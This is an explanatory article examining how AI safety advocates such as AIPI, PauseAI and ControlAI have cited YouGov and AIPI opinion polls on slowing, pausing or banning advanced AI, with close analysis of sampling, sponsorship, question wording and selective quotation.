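# How AI safety advocates have cited YouGov and AI Policy Institute polls

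## The pollsters, the advocates and what a poll can show

Since 2023, groups that want governments to slow, pause or strictly regulate the development of artificial intelligence (AI) have cited opinion polls as evidence that the public agrees with them. The figures appear on campaign pages, in the press and in legislatures, and many come from YouGov or the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). YouGov is a British polling company that surveys people online, sometimes on its own account and sometimes for paying clients. AIPI is a US group that commissions polls on AI and argues for regulation. A client who commissions a poll pays for it and usually helps to choose the questions. The polling company "fields" the survey, meaning it puts the questions to respondents and tabulates the answers.

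### How YouGov produces a figure

YouGov ran its first online surveys in Britain in 2000 and expanded to the US in 2006. Its respondents come from an opt-in panel, which any adult can sign up to join. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, it recruits members through advertising and partnerships with websites, records their demographic details when they join, and rewards completed surveys with points that they can eventually exchange for small sums. The chance that a given American will join the panel is unknown, whereas for a probability sample the pollster draws people at random, so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection.

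The company tries to make up for this by choosing whom to invite through a procedure called sample matching (YouGov, 2026). It draws a target sample from a statistical picture of the whole adult population, based on the census or a large government survey such as the American Community Survey, and then looks in its panel for people who resemble those in the sample. A general survey usually aims for 1,000 to 2,000 respondents.

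After the interviews, YouGov weights the responses by characteristics such as age, gender, race, education and presidential vote, and by some combinations of them. If people over 65 made up 22% of the population but 30% of respondents, for example, each of their answers would count as 22/30, or about 0.73, of a response, and everyone else's would count as slightly more than one.

Weighting can correct only the imbalances that the pollster has measured, as YouGov acknowledges. This limit matters for polls about AI because people who answer online surveys for points may well be more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age, education and politics. Weighting on those three traits would not remove that difference.

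How much this reduces accuracy varies from panel to panel. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* takes its title from the result of a test in the summer of 2021. Pew ran six online surveys of about 5,000 US adults each, three on probability-based panels and three on opt-in samples, and checked the answers against 28 benchmarks from government data. Pew masked the suppliers' names, however, so the test doesn't show how accurate YouGov is. In an earlier Pew comparison of nine opt-in surveys, YouGov did better than its competitors, according to Rivers (2016), in *Pew Research: YouGov consistently outperforms competitors on accuracy*. That is YouGov's own account of its success, but Pew designed the study.

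### What the name on a poll guarantees

"A YouGov poll" can mean either a survey that YouGov's editorial staff write and publish or one that the company runs for a client, who decides whether and how to publish the results. Carnegie California (2025), for example, designed the questions for a survey of 1,601 Californians on AI, and YouGov fielded it. There is nothing improper about this arrangement, but the questions are the client's, and so is much of the responsibility for them. Where a firm only carries out interviews to a client's specification, the British Polling Council, the industry's transparency body, holds the organisation that designed and commissioned the poll responsible for it, as John Curtice explained in 2015 in LSE's *Rules and practices of political opinion polls*.

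Pollsters push back against bad questions. The pollster Anthony Wells told Full Fact (2010) that few clients want to skew the answers and that most are just inexperienced at writing fair questions. Pollsters can also turn a job down, and pressure groups bring in too little money to be worth a damaged reputation. Wells advised judging a commissioned poll by its published tables, not by who paid for it.

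Under the British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure*, a published poll must name its client, and those tables must go online in full within two working days or be available on request. The rule on tables also covers a private poll once the client makes its results public. The rules apply only to polls conducted in the United Kingdom, so they don't cover AIPI's American surveys, although AIPI does publish toplines (tables that give each question's exact wording and the share choosing each answer). The rules also don't certify a poll's quality. *Making A Complaint* explains that the Council does not police wording or sampling and forbids members to use membership as an accreditation.

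Sometimes a poll's data are faulty. In April 2025 the Bible Society published a report, based on YouGov fieldwork, that put monthly churchgoing in England and Wales at 12%, up from 8% in 2018. The Society withdrew it in March 2026. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, YouGov had failed to apply some of its anti-fraud measures properly, and fraudulent respondents had shifted the main result by a few points. The Society had repeatedly asked YouGov for assurances and received them. The survey was unusually vulnerable because it had strict quotas for young people by ethnicity, so the episode does not discredit YouGov's ordinary national polls. It does show that even a well-known pollster's results need checking against a second source.

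### AIPI as sponsor and advocate

AIPI introduced itself to the public in August 2023 with a poll. YouGov had questioned 1,001 voters between 18 and 21 July, and the headline finding was that 72% wanted AI development to slow down. The press release gives the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% in one place and 86% in another, which shows why toplines matter. AIPI's founder and executive director, Daniel Colson, had earlier co-founded Reserve, a financial technology company.

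The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* argues that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that the institute (AIPI) would fill that gap. AIPI would use polling to establish itself with lawmakers as an expert, and it would "pressure lawmakers to take action". Its core mission was to demonstrate that the public had valid concerns and wanted regulation, so it had a stake in the results of its own polls.

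On its current website, the AI Policy Institute describes itself more neutrally, as an "independent research organization". Colson separately runs the AI Policy Network, a non-profit that lobbies. The institute's donors share its concern about AI. In a 2026 appeal on the charity funding site Manifund, the institute set a 2026 budget of $3.87 million, compared with spending of $1.12 million in 2025, with about a quarter going to polling, research and events. It put its funding over the previous twelve months at roughly $2.3 million. The two grants it itemised total $1.635 million, and both came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival.

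In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, an opinion-research review published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) explain that a sponsor with an interest in the results may publish only the convenient ones or unintentionally tilt a question. Their evidence on funding comes mostly from medicine, where industry funding is associated with pro-industry conclusions, so it is a reason to examine AI polls closely but does not show that they are biased.

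AIPI's roles as pollster and advocate overlapped most visibly in 2024, over SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. In August, the AI Policy Institute's *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* presented a survey of 1,000 voters as an "undeniable public mandate" for the stricter version of the bill. Critics had by then objected to the polling on SB 1047, and in September AIPI responded by writing a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of AI regulation. The question described the bill, then gave the case against it and the case for it. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. This was a good answer to the charge of slanted wording, since a majority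 still supported the bill when a sceptic had helped write the question. But the question was more than 130 words long, and it measured what people thought after a short briefing on a bill that many of them may not have known about.

A related complaint is about forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick between stated options instead of supporting or opposing one proposal. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, attacked an AI survey by another firm, Blue Rose Research, for "leading questions and false choices". AIPI also relies on forced choices. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it defends them by saying that it pairs each option with the strongest objection to it and publishes every question in full. It also cites a 2023 check in which YouGov put a set of AIPI's questions to its own panel and got similar answers. That is reassuring about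 the panels AIPI uses, but YouGov kept the wording identical, so the check does not show whether the wording was fair.

The terms "AIPI poll" and "YouGov poll" are not interchangeable, because AIPI has used several sources of respondents and YouGov asks many questions about AI that AIPI had no part in.

| AIPI survey | Who answered | Source of respondents | Stated margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
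| July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | YouGov | ±3.3 points |
| August 2024 | 1,000 California voters | Online, no supplier named | ±4.9 points |
| September 2024 | 1,018 likely California voters | Online web panels, no supplier named | ±3.5 points |
| June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Opt-in panels from Cint, a marketplace for survey respondents | ±4.2 points |

### Sampling error and wording

A margin of error estimates how far a poll result may be off because the pollster happened to reach some people and not others. For a simple random sample of *n* people, a share *p* of whom give a particular answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters normally quote it for *p* = 0.5. For AIPI's launch poll, which had 1,001 respondents, that gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1001), or about 3 percentage points either way.

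All the margins in the table are wider than this, most likely because of weighting. Counting some answers more than others reduces the effective sample size. A random sample of about 545 people would have a margin of 4.2 points, and one of about 400 would have a margin of 4.9 points. The formula also assumes random selection, which an opt-in panel does not use.

Wording can shift a poll result by much more than 4.9 points. In August 2024 the polling firm Bold Decision asked likely California voters about SB 1047 after a description that stressed the criticisms. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported 28% in support and 46% against. A few weeks later, AIPI's joint poll with Ball found 62% in support. With samples of ordinary size, chance does not explain a 34-point difference in support. Different panels may account for some of the gap, but most of it is probably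 a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is worded or introduced.

Pollsters can introduce framing effects without meaning to. Dreksler and colleagues point out that earlier questions affect answers to later ones. For example, answering a question about crime rates changes how someone then feels about safety. Respondents also try to stay consistent with their earlier answers. People with no opinion tend to give one if there is no "don't know" option, and only 11% of the AI survey questions in the reviewers' database had one. Some polls present arguments before asking for a view, and those who cite the results often leave the arguments out.

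Selective quotation can mislead even when the question is fair. The review cites a survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics in which 43% of adults thought the risks and benefits of AI were equal, 28% saw more risks than benefits and 14% saw more benefits than risks. Quoting only the last two figures would suggest two pessimists for every optimist and leave out the largest group.

### Five claims that a poll may support

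The campaign groups that quote these polls want different things. PauseAI, a largely volunteer movement, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can build them safely. ControlAI, a London non-profit, wants binding rules on the most powerful systems and a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all tasks. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In 2025 it asked for a ban on superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and there is scientific consensus that it can be safe. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, asks governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

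A poll could help these groups by supporting any of five claims:

1. People are worried about AI.
2. They want its development to go more slowly.
3. They want a pause, a temporary halt to some or all development of advanced AI.
4. They want regulation.
5. They want a ban or an international treaty.

Evidence for one item on the list does not support the next. A voter's worry, for example, doesn't show which policy they want. A worried voter may want stricter testing, or may want the US to build the technology before China does. Dreksler and colleagues warn that knowing how concerned people are is not enough to tell what their other attitudes are or how they will vote.

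Laboratories keep working during a slowdown, so someone who wants longer testing between releases can choose "slow down" without wanting anyone to stop. A pause also needs a scope, a length and a condition for ending it, and a respondent's answer may depend on any of these.

Wanting a pause is also different from wanting regulation. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to pause voluntarily and called on governments to step in only if the companies refused. Rules can also apply to an industry that is moving at full speed, as they do in aviation. And people may want rules while doubting the rule-makers. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 68% of British adults had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

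AIPI's own June 2026 survey most clearly shows the gap between support for regulation and support for a ban. In it, 63% chose a ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. A treaty also raises the question of whether other countries would sign and comply. Academic researchers tend to measure such attitudes separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI down with three statements about public campaigns and government regulation. It measures support for banning AI with another set, with items on smarter-than-human AI, very large data centres and sentient machines.

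All five claims are about which side people take, not about salience, which is how much an issue matters to them compared with other issues. Politicians tend to care a good deal about salience. At its launch, the AI Policy Institute argued that large majorities gave politicians a reason to back a slowdown, but conceded in the next sentence that AI was less salient than other political topics.

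## American polls on pausing and slowing AI

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 gave pollsters a concrete proposal to ask about. On 3 April YouGov (2023) put three questions to 20,810 US adults, more than ten times its usual sample. The second was about the letter. YouGov told respondents that "more than 1,000 technology leaders" had called for a pause of at least six months on "certain large-scale AI systems", citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of the respondents, 41% strongly supported a pause, 28% somewhat supported one, 13% opposed one and 18% were unsure.

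### Support for a six-month pause

The poll found 69% in favour of a pause and 13% against. That gap is too large to be sampling error, since a random sample of the same size would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. The wording is a bigger worry, because respondents were told that technology leaders wanted a pause, and why, but not that anyone disagreed.

After feedback on social media and from journalists, YouGov tested whether the question's wording affected the result. Between 7 and 11 April it surveyed 1,000 adult citizens, randomly assigning each person one of three versions of the question. The original wording got 61% support. A version that left out the letter got 57%, and one that added the views of the letter's critics got 60%. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least among the versions it tried. That seems right, although only about 330 people saw each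 version, too few to detect a shift of three or four points.

The drop in support from 69% on 3 April to 61% about a week later is harder to explain, because the wording was the same. Chance could account for part of the drop but probably not all of it. Question order doesn't explain the rest, since the second survey raised the subject of extinction before asking about the pause, which should if anything have increased support. YouGov noted that its first survey came shortly after the letter's release, so news coverage may have contributed. "About 60%" is the safer figure to quote, since 69% is higher than any result in YouGov's retest.

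Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked a deliberately more neutral question later that month. It told 2,444 US adults only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and it included the opposing view of others. Support was 51% and opposition 25%, with 20% neutral and 4% answering "don't know". Rethink compared this with the 58–61% it reported for YouGov's wordings (YouGov's own article puts the lowest at 57%) and suggested that the more neutral framing might explain the gap. But the YouGov wording that mentioned critics was also fairly neutral, and support was still 60%. The neutral answer option may matter more, because a fifth of Rethink's respondents chose it and YouGov didn't offer one.

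| Survey (2023) | What respondents considered | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Six-month pause, after hearing of the letter | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The same wording | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Six-month pause, with the letter and its critics | 60% | 20% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Six-month pause, no mention of the letter | 57% | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Pause, with leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% |
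| YouGov, June | Six-month pause | 56% | 20% |
| AIPI, July | "Legally enforced" pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

The last two rows come from AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list the research group updated until January 2024. A separate AI Impacts summary, *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), includes another YouGov result, with 80% in support and 19% opposed. Almost nobody is left undecided, so YouGov probably omitted the "not sure" option, and omitting it would raise both numbers.

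Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more in every version, which is good evidence that Americans in 2023 liked the idea of a pause. But the pause they were asked about was modest. YouGov asked about a six-month pause on "some kinds" of development and did not say who would enforce it. Rethink thought some of its respondents might have pictured a voluntary pause by companies. When AIPI specified a legally enforced pause, support slipped to just below half. PauseAI wants an international treaty with no fixed end date, which goes further than even the pause AIPI described.

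A ban on all new AI research was much less popular. In a March 2023 poll of Americans by the research firm Public First, 24% called it a good idea and 48% called it a bad one. AI Impacts concluded that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. Bans aimed only at smarter-than-human AI had more support. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a US research group, 62.9% favoured such a ban and 69.1% supported a six-month pause. PauseAI lists this survey on its polls page.

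### The 72% who preferred slowing down

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) introduced itself with a July 2023 survey, and campaigners were still quoting a figure from it in 2026. AIPI reported in its press release that 72% of voters preferred slowing down AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. These two numbers appear to come from different questions.

According to AI Impacts' question-by-question record of the survey, AIPI asked voters about speed in two ways. In one question, they chose between "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" and "We should more quickly develop and deploy artificial intelligence", and favored slowing down by 72% to 12%. In the other, they read brief arguments, then chose between "We should go slowly and deliberately" and "We should speed up development", and favored going slowly by 82% to 8%. The release seems to have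 paired the 72% from one question with the 8% from the other.

The slip is minor, since 72% to 12% is still six to one, but it meant that different versions of the result circulated from the start. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported 72% in favour of slowing down, while the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* reported 82%, with 8% for speeding up. The AI Policy Institute now correctly pairs 82% with 8% on its home page, but describes them as the shares who prefer slowing AI down and speeding it up. Going "slowly and deliberately" is not quite the same as slowing down. Few people oppose being deliberate, and a voter who thought the laboratories were already careful enough could have chosen that answer.

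Neither question offered the option of continuing at around the current pace. Public First's March survey did, and it was the most popular answer, chosen by 39%, while 33% wanted slower development and 11% wanted faster. The missing option probably explains much of the difference between 33% and 72%, but it can't explain all of it, because the surveys were four months apart and used different samples.

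The release gives two figures for an accidental catastrophe, 83% and 86%. The breakdown in AI Impacts' record adds up to 86%: 28% thought such an event extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely. Only 7% answered "not at all". The 83% is most likely a mistake, though AIPI still displays it on its home page.

The larger problem with the 86% figure is the response scale. AIPI offered three degrees of "likely" but only one "unlikely" option, so a voter who thought a catastrophe possible but improbable had no good option except "somewhat likely". The two stronger answers together drew 53%. The phrase "catastrophic event" is also broader than extinction and could cover a power cut or a stock-market crash.

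### From press release to campaign page

AIPI gave the survey to the news site Axios first. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported the 72%, the 8% and the 86%, named both AIPI and YouGov, and said that AIPI "favors a cautious approach to AI deployment". It also warned that people who support regulation don't necessarily trust politicians to get the rules right. Readers could see who had paid for the poll and what the sponsor wanted, but not how the questions were worded, so they could not tell that 72% and 8% didn't match or that the choice had only two sides.

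A month later, Sigal Samuel wrote in Vox about a second AI Policy Institute poll, for which YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters between 2 and 6 September. The article, headlined "AI that's smarter than humans? Americans say a firm 'no thank you,'" was about whether to build superhuman AI at all, not how fast to develop it. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don't Want "Super AI"*, Samuel argued that Americans had learned from social media to distrust technology executives and were asking whether the benefits of such a system would justify its costs. Peter Biles, who wrote the Mind Matters piece, took the poll as a reason to slow technology down "a little bit". This claim is weaker than opposition to superintelligence, but it still doesn't match the question the poll asked.

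PauseAI collects poll results for its supporters and for the press. In October 2024, its *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* reported that 72% of respondents wanted to slow AI down, 8% wanted to speed it up and 83% thought it could accidentally cause a catastrophe. It credited all three figures to YouGov, and the latest version keeps that line unchanged. The figures match AIPI's press release, including the 83%, which is an error in the release's opening lines. The release's list of findings gives the correct 86%. PauseAI credits AIPI for another result on the same page, so the omission of its name here looks like carelessness rather than concealment. Readers will still take the survey for YouGov's own, and they cannot tell from the page that a group that argues for regulation chose the questions.

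PauseAI also lists less favorable poll results. In one AIPI poll, only 49% supported a treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI. PauseAI also cites a Rethink Priorities survey on the Center for AI Safety's statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) reports that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, and PauseAI gives both figures.

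PauseAI's record on the pause itself is less even. The 2024 version included Rethink's pause result, rounded slightly to 50% in support and 25% opposed, but the latest version omits it. The latest version keeps the Sentience Institute's 69.1% in favour of a six-month pause and adds a result from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, in which American support for a government-mandated pause rises from 56% to 66%. Age can't explain why the Rethink figure was dropped, because PauseAI kept AIPI's numbers from three months later. There may be an innocent reason, but PauseAI has removed the lowest of the pause results and kept the higher ones. Neither version has included AIPI's finding of 49% support for a legally enforced pause, which comes from the same survey as the 72% and is much closer to what PauseAI is asking for.

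Other groups have cited the survey more carefully. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, a US consumer-advocacy group, credits the 72% to both YouGov and AIPI and dates it to August 2023. The date is useful because opinion on a new technology can change a lot in three years. AIPI's home page, however, gives its 2023 results in the present tense, including the finding that 54% of voters "believe" human-level AI will arrive within five years, which for those voters meant by 2028.

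### Concern about extinction

In the third question of its April 2023 survey, YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of the respondents, 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned, a total of 46%.

YouGov's follow-up also tested whether the questions before the pause question, which mentioned superhuman intelligence and profound risks, had primed people. It moved the pause question to the end, asked first about human extinction in general, and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. Even with these changes, the figure was again 46%.

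Rethink pointed out that someone who says they are "concerned" about extinction may mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. People also seem to use the word loosely. In the follow-up survey, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race. When YouGov asked about extinction from any cause, before naming one, only 43% were concerned, fewer than for AI alone. These answers are inconsistent, since extinction by AI is one way of going extinct. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general case that includes it.

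The answer options also matter. AIPI reported that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, 30 points above YouGov's figure. According to AI Impacts' record, AIPI had asked how concerned voters were, with the options extremely, very, somewhat or not at all concerned. YouGov's scale also included "not very concerned". Some people who would have chosen that option probably told AIPI they were "somewhat" concerned. Answer options affect probability estimates too. AI Impacts found two 2023 surveys in which the median American put the chance of extinction from AI this century, or within a hundred years, at 1% and at 15%. Respondents in the survey with the 1% median chose from six options, of which 1% was the third lowest.

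Questions that make people compare threats avoid some of these difficulties, because respondents can't agree that everything is worrying. In YouGov's follow-up, AI came fifth of nine possible causes of extinction by level of concern, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). Rethink Priorities asked people to name the most likely cause. Only 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war, and AI ranked last of the five specific threats. Rethink also found that 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives.

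Two years later, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of extinction. Sixteen percent picked AI, about the same as volcanoes and tsunamis (15%) but fewer than picked nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), pandemics (26%) or asteroids (22%). The rise from 4% to 16% is not evidence of growing alarm, because respondents could pick three causes instead of one, which made each cause more likely to be picked.

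These results are consistent with the 46%. A person can be concerned about AI and more concerned about nuclear war, and in its statement the Center for AI Safety asks only that AI rank alongside such threats. But the results are evidence against the stronger reading that nearly half of Americans regard AI as a leading danger to humanity. Rethink warned against that reading, saying that a large "concerned" figure may lead readers to imagine widespread, active emotional engagement that isn't there.

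The extinction figure has hardly moved since. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) repeated the question with 1,099 adult citizens and found that 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 45%. This steadiness is surprising because AI had become far more capable in those three years. In the same survey, far more respondents were very concerned about nearer harms: 63% about deepfakes, 54% about the erosion of privacy and 45% about the replacement of jobs.

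### "Too fast" in 2026

Since then, the more quotable American numbers have been about how fast AI is advancing. A YouGov poll for *The Economist* on 9–11 May 2026 found that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast and 2% too slowly. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question between 29 May and 1 June, 65% answered "too quickly", 22% "about the right pace" and 1% "too slowly". The drop from 71% to 65% may be due more to the different question than to a shift in opinion.

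This is better evidence of unease about speed than AIPI's 72% was, because people content with the current pace could say so. The unease also crosses party lines, as 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said "too quickly" in the later poll. Comparison with Public First's March 2023 poll, in which 33% favored slowing down, suggests that opinion has shifted a long way, but the two questions differ too much to quantify the shift.

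Even so, someone who answers "too fast" has judged the present speed without endorsing a pause or any other remedy. They might want fewer data centres, protection for workers or a slower rollout at their own office. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), which covered the May poll, linked the 71% mainly to economic worries. In that poll, 64% of respondents thought it unlikely that AI would bring gains for everyone, and about half were somewhat or very worried about losing jobs they relied on. A halt to training new models would do little for a person whose employer is replacing staff with existing ones.

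Fear of superintelligence can explain only part of the view that AI is advancing too quickly. In the poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov also asked about AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence would kill all of humanity, whoever built it. Without being told whose claim it was, 22% of respondents agreed and 50% disagreed. Even if everyone who agreed also thought AI was advancing too quickly, they would make up only about a third of the 65% who thought so.

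The AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) 2023 survey is the best guide to how many people who support slowing AI would also support pausing it, because it asked the same voters about several versions of the idea. It found that 72% wanted to slow AI development and deployment, 62% agreed that it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 49% supported a legally enforced pause. Support for the pause was therefore about a third lower than support for slowing down. In AIPI's 2026 survey, voters also preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban. YouGov published no question about a pause from its spring 2026 survey on AI, but it did publish one about regulation, in which 75% of Americans wanted more.

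## ControlAI's YouGov polls and the British Parliament

ControlAI commissioned YouGov polls of the British public in October 2023 and January 2025. In both, 60% of respondents supported banning AI that is smarter than humans. ControlAI has described its results as a public mandate. By early 2026, members of both Houses of Parliament were calling for such a ban, but they cited warnings from scientists and company heads rather than ControlAI's figures.

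### A treaty, a watchdog and a slowdown

YouGov ran the first survey on 18 and 19 October 2023, and ControlAI published the results a week before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), 78% supported a global watchdog for AI and 8% opposed one. Sixty percent supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI, and 57% supported slowing the increase in AI capabilities, while 24% opposed slowing it.

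In Britain a ban had slightly more support than a slowdown, whereas in AIPI's American survey of July 2023, support fell as the measure became stricter, from 72% for slowing down to 49% for a legally enforced pause. One explanation is that slowing AI down could affect tools people already use, while the treaty would forbid something that doesn't exist yet. The three-point gap in Britain is too small to show that a ban is really more popular. Still, respondents don't seem to have treated a slowdown as a milder version of a ban, which suits ControlAI because it is happy for specialised AI to go ahead.

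ControlAI describes the 60% figure in three ways: as support for a treaty, as a belief that public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging, and as a belief that policy should "not just delay but outright prevent" superhuman capabilities. These could be separate questions that got the same result, or one question paraphrased in different ways. The difference matters because someone might support a treaty, which would also bind other countries, but oppose a ban that only Britain observed. ControlAI's article paraphrases the questions but links to the full results.

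ControlAI probably used much the same questions as two that AIPI asked Americans, since it describes its own in very similar terms. PauseAI quotes the wording of both AIPI questions. One asked about "an international treaty to ban any 'smarter-than-human' artificial intelligence", which 49% supported and 20% opposed. The other asked about "preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities", which 70% supported and 14% opposed. If the questions were much the same, support for a treaty was 11 points higher in Britain than in the United States.

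In the British poll, 74% agreed that policy should aim to stop AI from *quickly* acquiring superhuman abilities, while 60% wanted to prevent AI from acquiring them at all. So at least 14% of respondents objected to a fast arrival without supporting outright prevention.

The Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an ally of ControlAI, was then putting up billboards in London to ask for a pause. It told supporters in a newsletter that 74% thought it "crucial" to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities. It had left out the word "rapidly" and so attached the higher figure to the stricter position.

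ControlAI also switches between "smarter-than-human" and "superintelligent" AI when it describes the treaty, which probably does little harm. Superintelligent AI is the more capable of the two, so anyone who would ban AI that is merely smarter than humans should also want to ban superintelligence. But respondents don't always answer logically, and they may imagine different things when they read the two terms.

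### How firm the opinions were

YouGov let people answer "don't know", an option many AI polls leave out. When it asked whether companies should have to register large training runs (the computing jobs that produce new AI models), 74% agreed, 8% disagreed and 18% didn't know. When it asked whether policy should regulate the creation of AI models, as opposed to their use, 71% agreed, 9% disagreed and 20% didn't know. ControlAI took the low "don't know" shares as a sign of real support, given how technical the questions were.

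The poll results may equally mean that people were answering a simpler question. Four in five British adults are unlikely to have had a view on training runs before YouGov asked. More likely, many of them approved of the general idea of monitoring AI companies. In a July 2024 survey by the research firm Public First, 40% of British adults said they hadn't known that leading laboratories were trying to build superintelligence, which supports this reading. People who learn of a project from a questionnaire can still react sincerely, but their reaction may change when they hear more.

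In the same survey, only 21% thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, so the opposition to superintelligence in ControlAI's results is not just a product of its own questionnaire.

ControlAI went further and concluded that neither major party "risks alienating a meaningful portion of its electorate" by adopting AI safety policies. That holds for the watchdog, which 8% of respondents opposed, but not obviously for a slowdown, which about a quarter opposed. It also depends on how much voters care about AI compared with other issues. In the poll, 66% agreed that AI was important for public policy, including 73% of Labour voters and 63% of Conservatives. This is some evidence that people cared, but it is easy to agree that a single issue is important. Without a comparison with the health service or the cost of living, the 66% figure can't show whether AI would change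 anyone's vote.

### What changed by January 2025

For the second poll, YouGov surveyed 2,344 UK adults on 16 and 17 January 2025. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about two points, so chance can't account for any of the majorities. Some topics closely matched those polled in 2023.

| Subject | October 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI becoming superhuman quickly | 74% for preventing it | 73% for halting it |
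| Smarter-than-human AI | 60% for a treaty to ban it | 60% for prohibiting it |
| Large-scale computing | 74% for registering large training runs | 76% for monitoring large computing clusters |
| Trust in technology chief executives | 12% | 9% |

The two 60% figures may not show that support for a ban held steady. The earlier one is for an international treaty, while the later one, in ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), is for a prohibition, with no mention of other countries. If the questions differed as much as the descriptions do, the match is partly a coincidence. The figures for trust are doubtful for another reason. ControlAI's 2023 article describes the 12% as people with "much or little trust", which can't be what YouGov asked.

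The highest figure in the second poll was 87%, which ControlAI describes as support for "a safety regime for AI development". Perrigo (2025), in the TIME article *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, describes it as support for a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. The descriptions differ because a company could develop a system for years without releasing it. On either description, the measure is much milder than a ban on smarter-than-human AI. A proof-of-safety requirement would still let a company release such a system if it could show that the system was safe. Since 60% of respondents supported the ban, at least 27% supported the milder measure but not the ban.

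People were also more willing to prohibit some kinds of AI than others. Three quarters would prohibit AI that could break out of its environment, 63% would prohibit AI that could repeatedly improve itself, and 60% would prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans. ControlAI sees all three as routes to the same loss of control. But the public seems to find the case for a ban strongest when the question itself describes a failure, such as an AI breaking out, and weaker when it describes a smarter AI, which might also cure diseases.

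Unlike the 2023 article, ControlAI's 2025 summary gives no figures for opposition or "don't know". Support of 60% looks very different with 10% opposed than with 30% opposed, and in 2023 ControlAI reported opposition ranging from 5% (to a ban on deepfakes) to 24% (to a slowdown). A reader would have to look in YouGov's tables for the missing shares and the exact questions, which the British Polling Council's rules require the company to make available.

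The summary also describes a forced choice between "the current unregulated approach" and a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers". ControlAI reports that respondents "decisively" preferred the framework. If the question resembled this description, it was badly biased, because it included the framework's intended benefit but no drawback. Support might have been lower if the question had also mentioned a possible drawback, such as slower economic growth.

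### The TIME exclusive

ControlAI gave the results to TIME, which published them as an exclusive on 6 February 2025, a few days before political leaders and technology executives met in Paris for an AI summit. Sixteen British lawmakers from both major parties signed a statement that accompanied the poll. It called for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and argued that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, while specialised AI would boost growth and public services.

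Perrigo named YouGov and ControlAI, gave the sample size and dates, and quoted ControlAI's executive director, Andrea Miotti, arguing for the laws that respondents had been asked about, so a careful reader could see that the sponsor had an interest in the results. The article was less reliable on trends. It said the poll reflected "growing public anxieties" about AI that could match or outdo humans, but ControlAI's own figures had barely changed since 2023.

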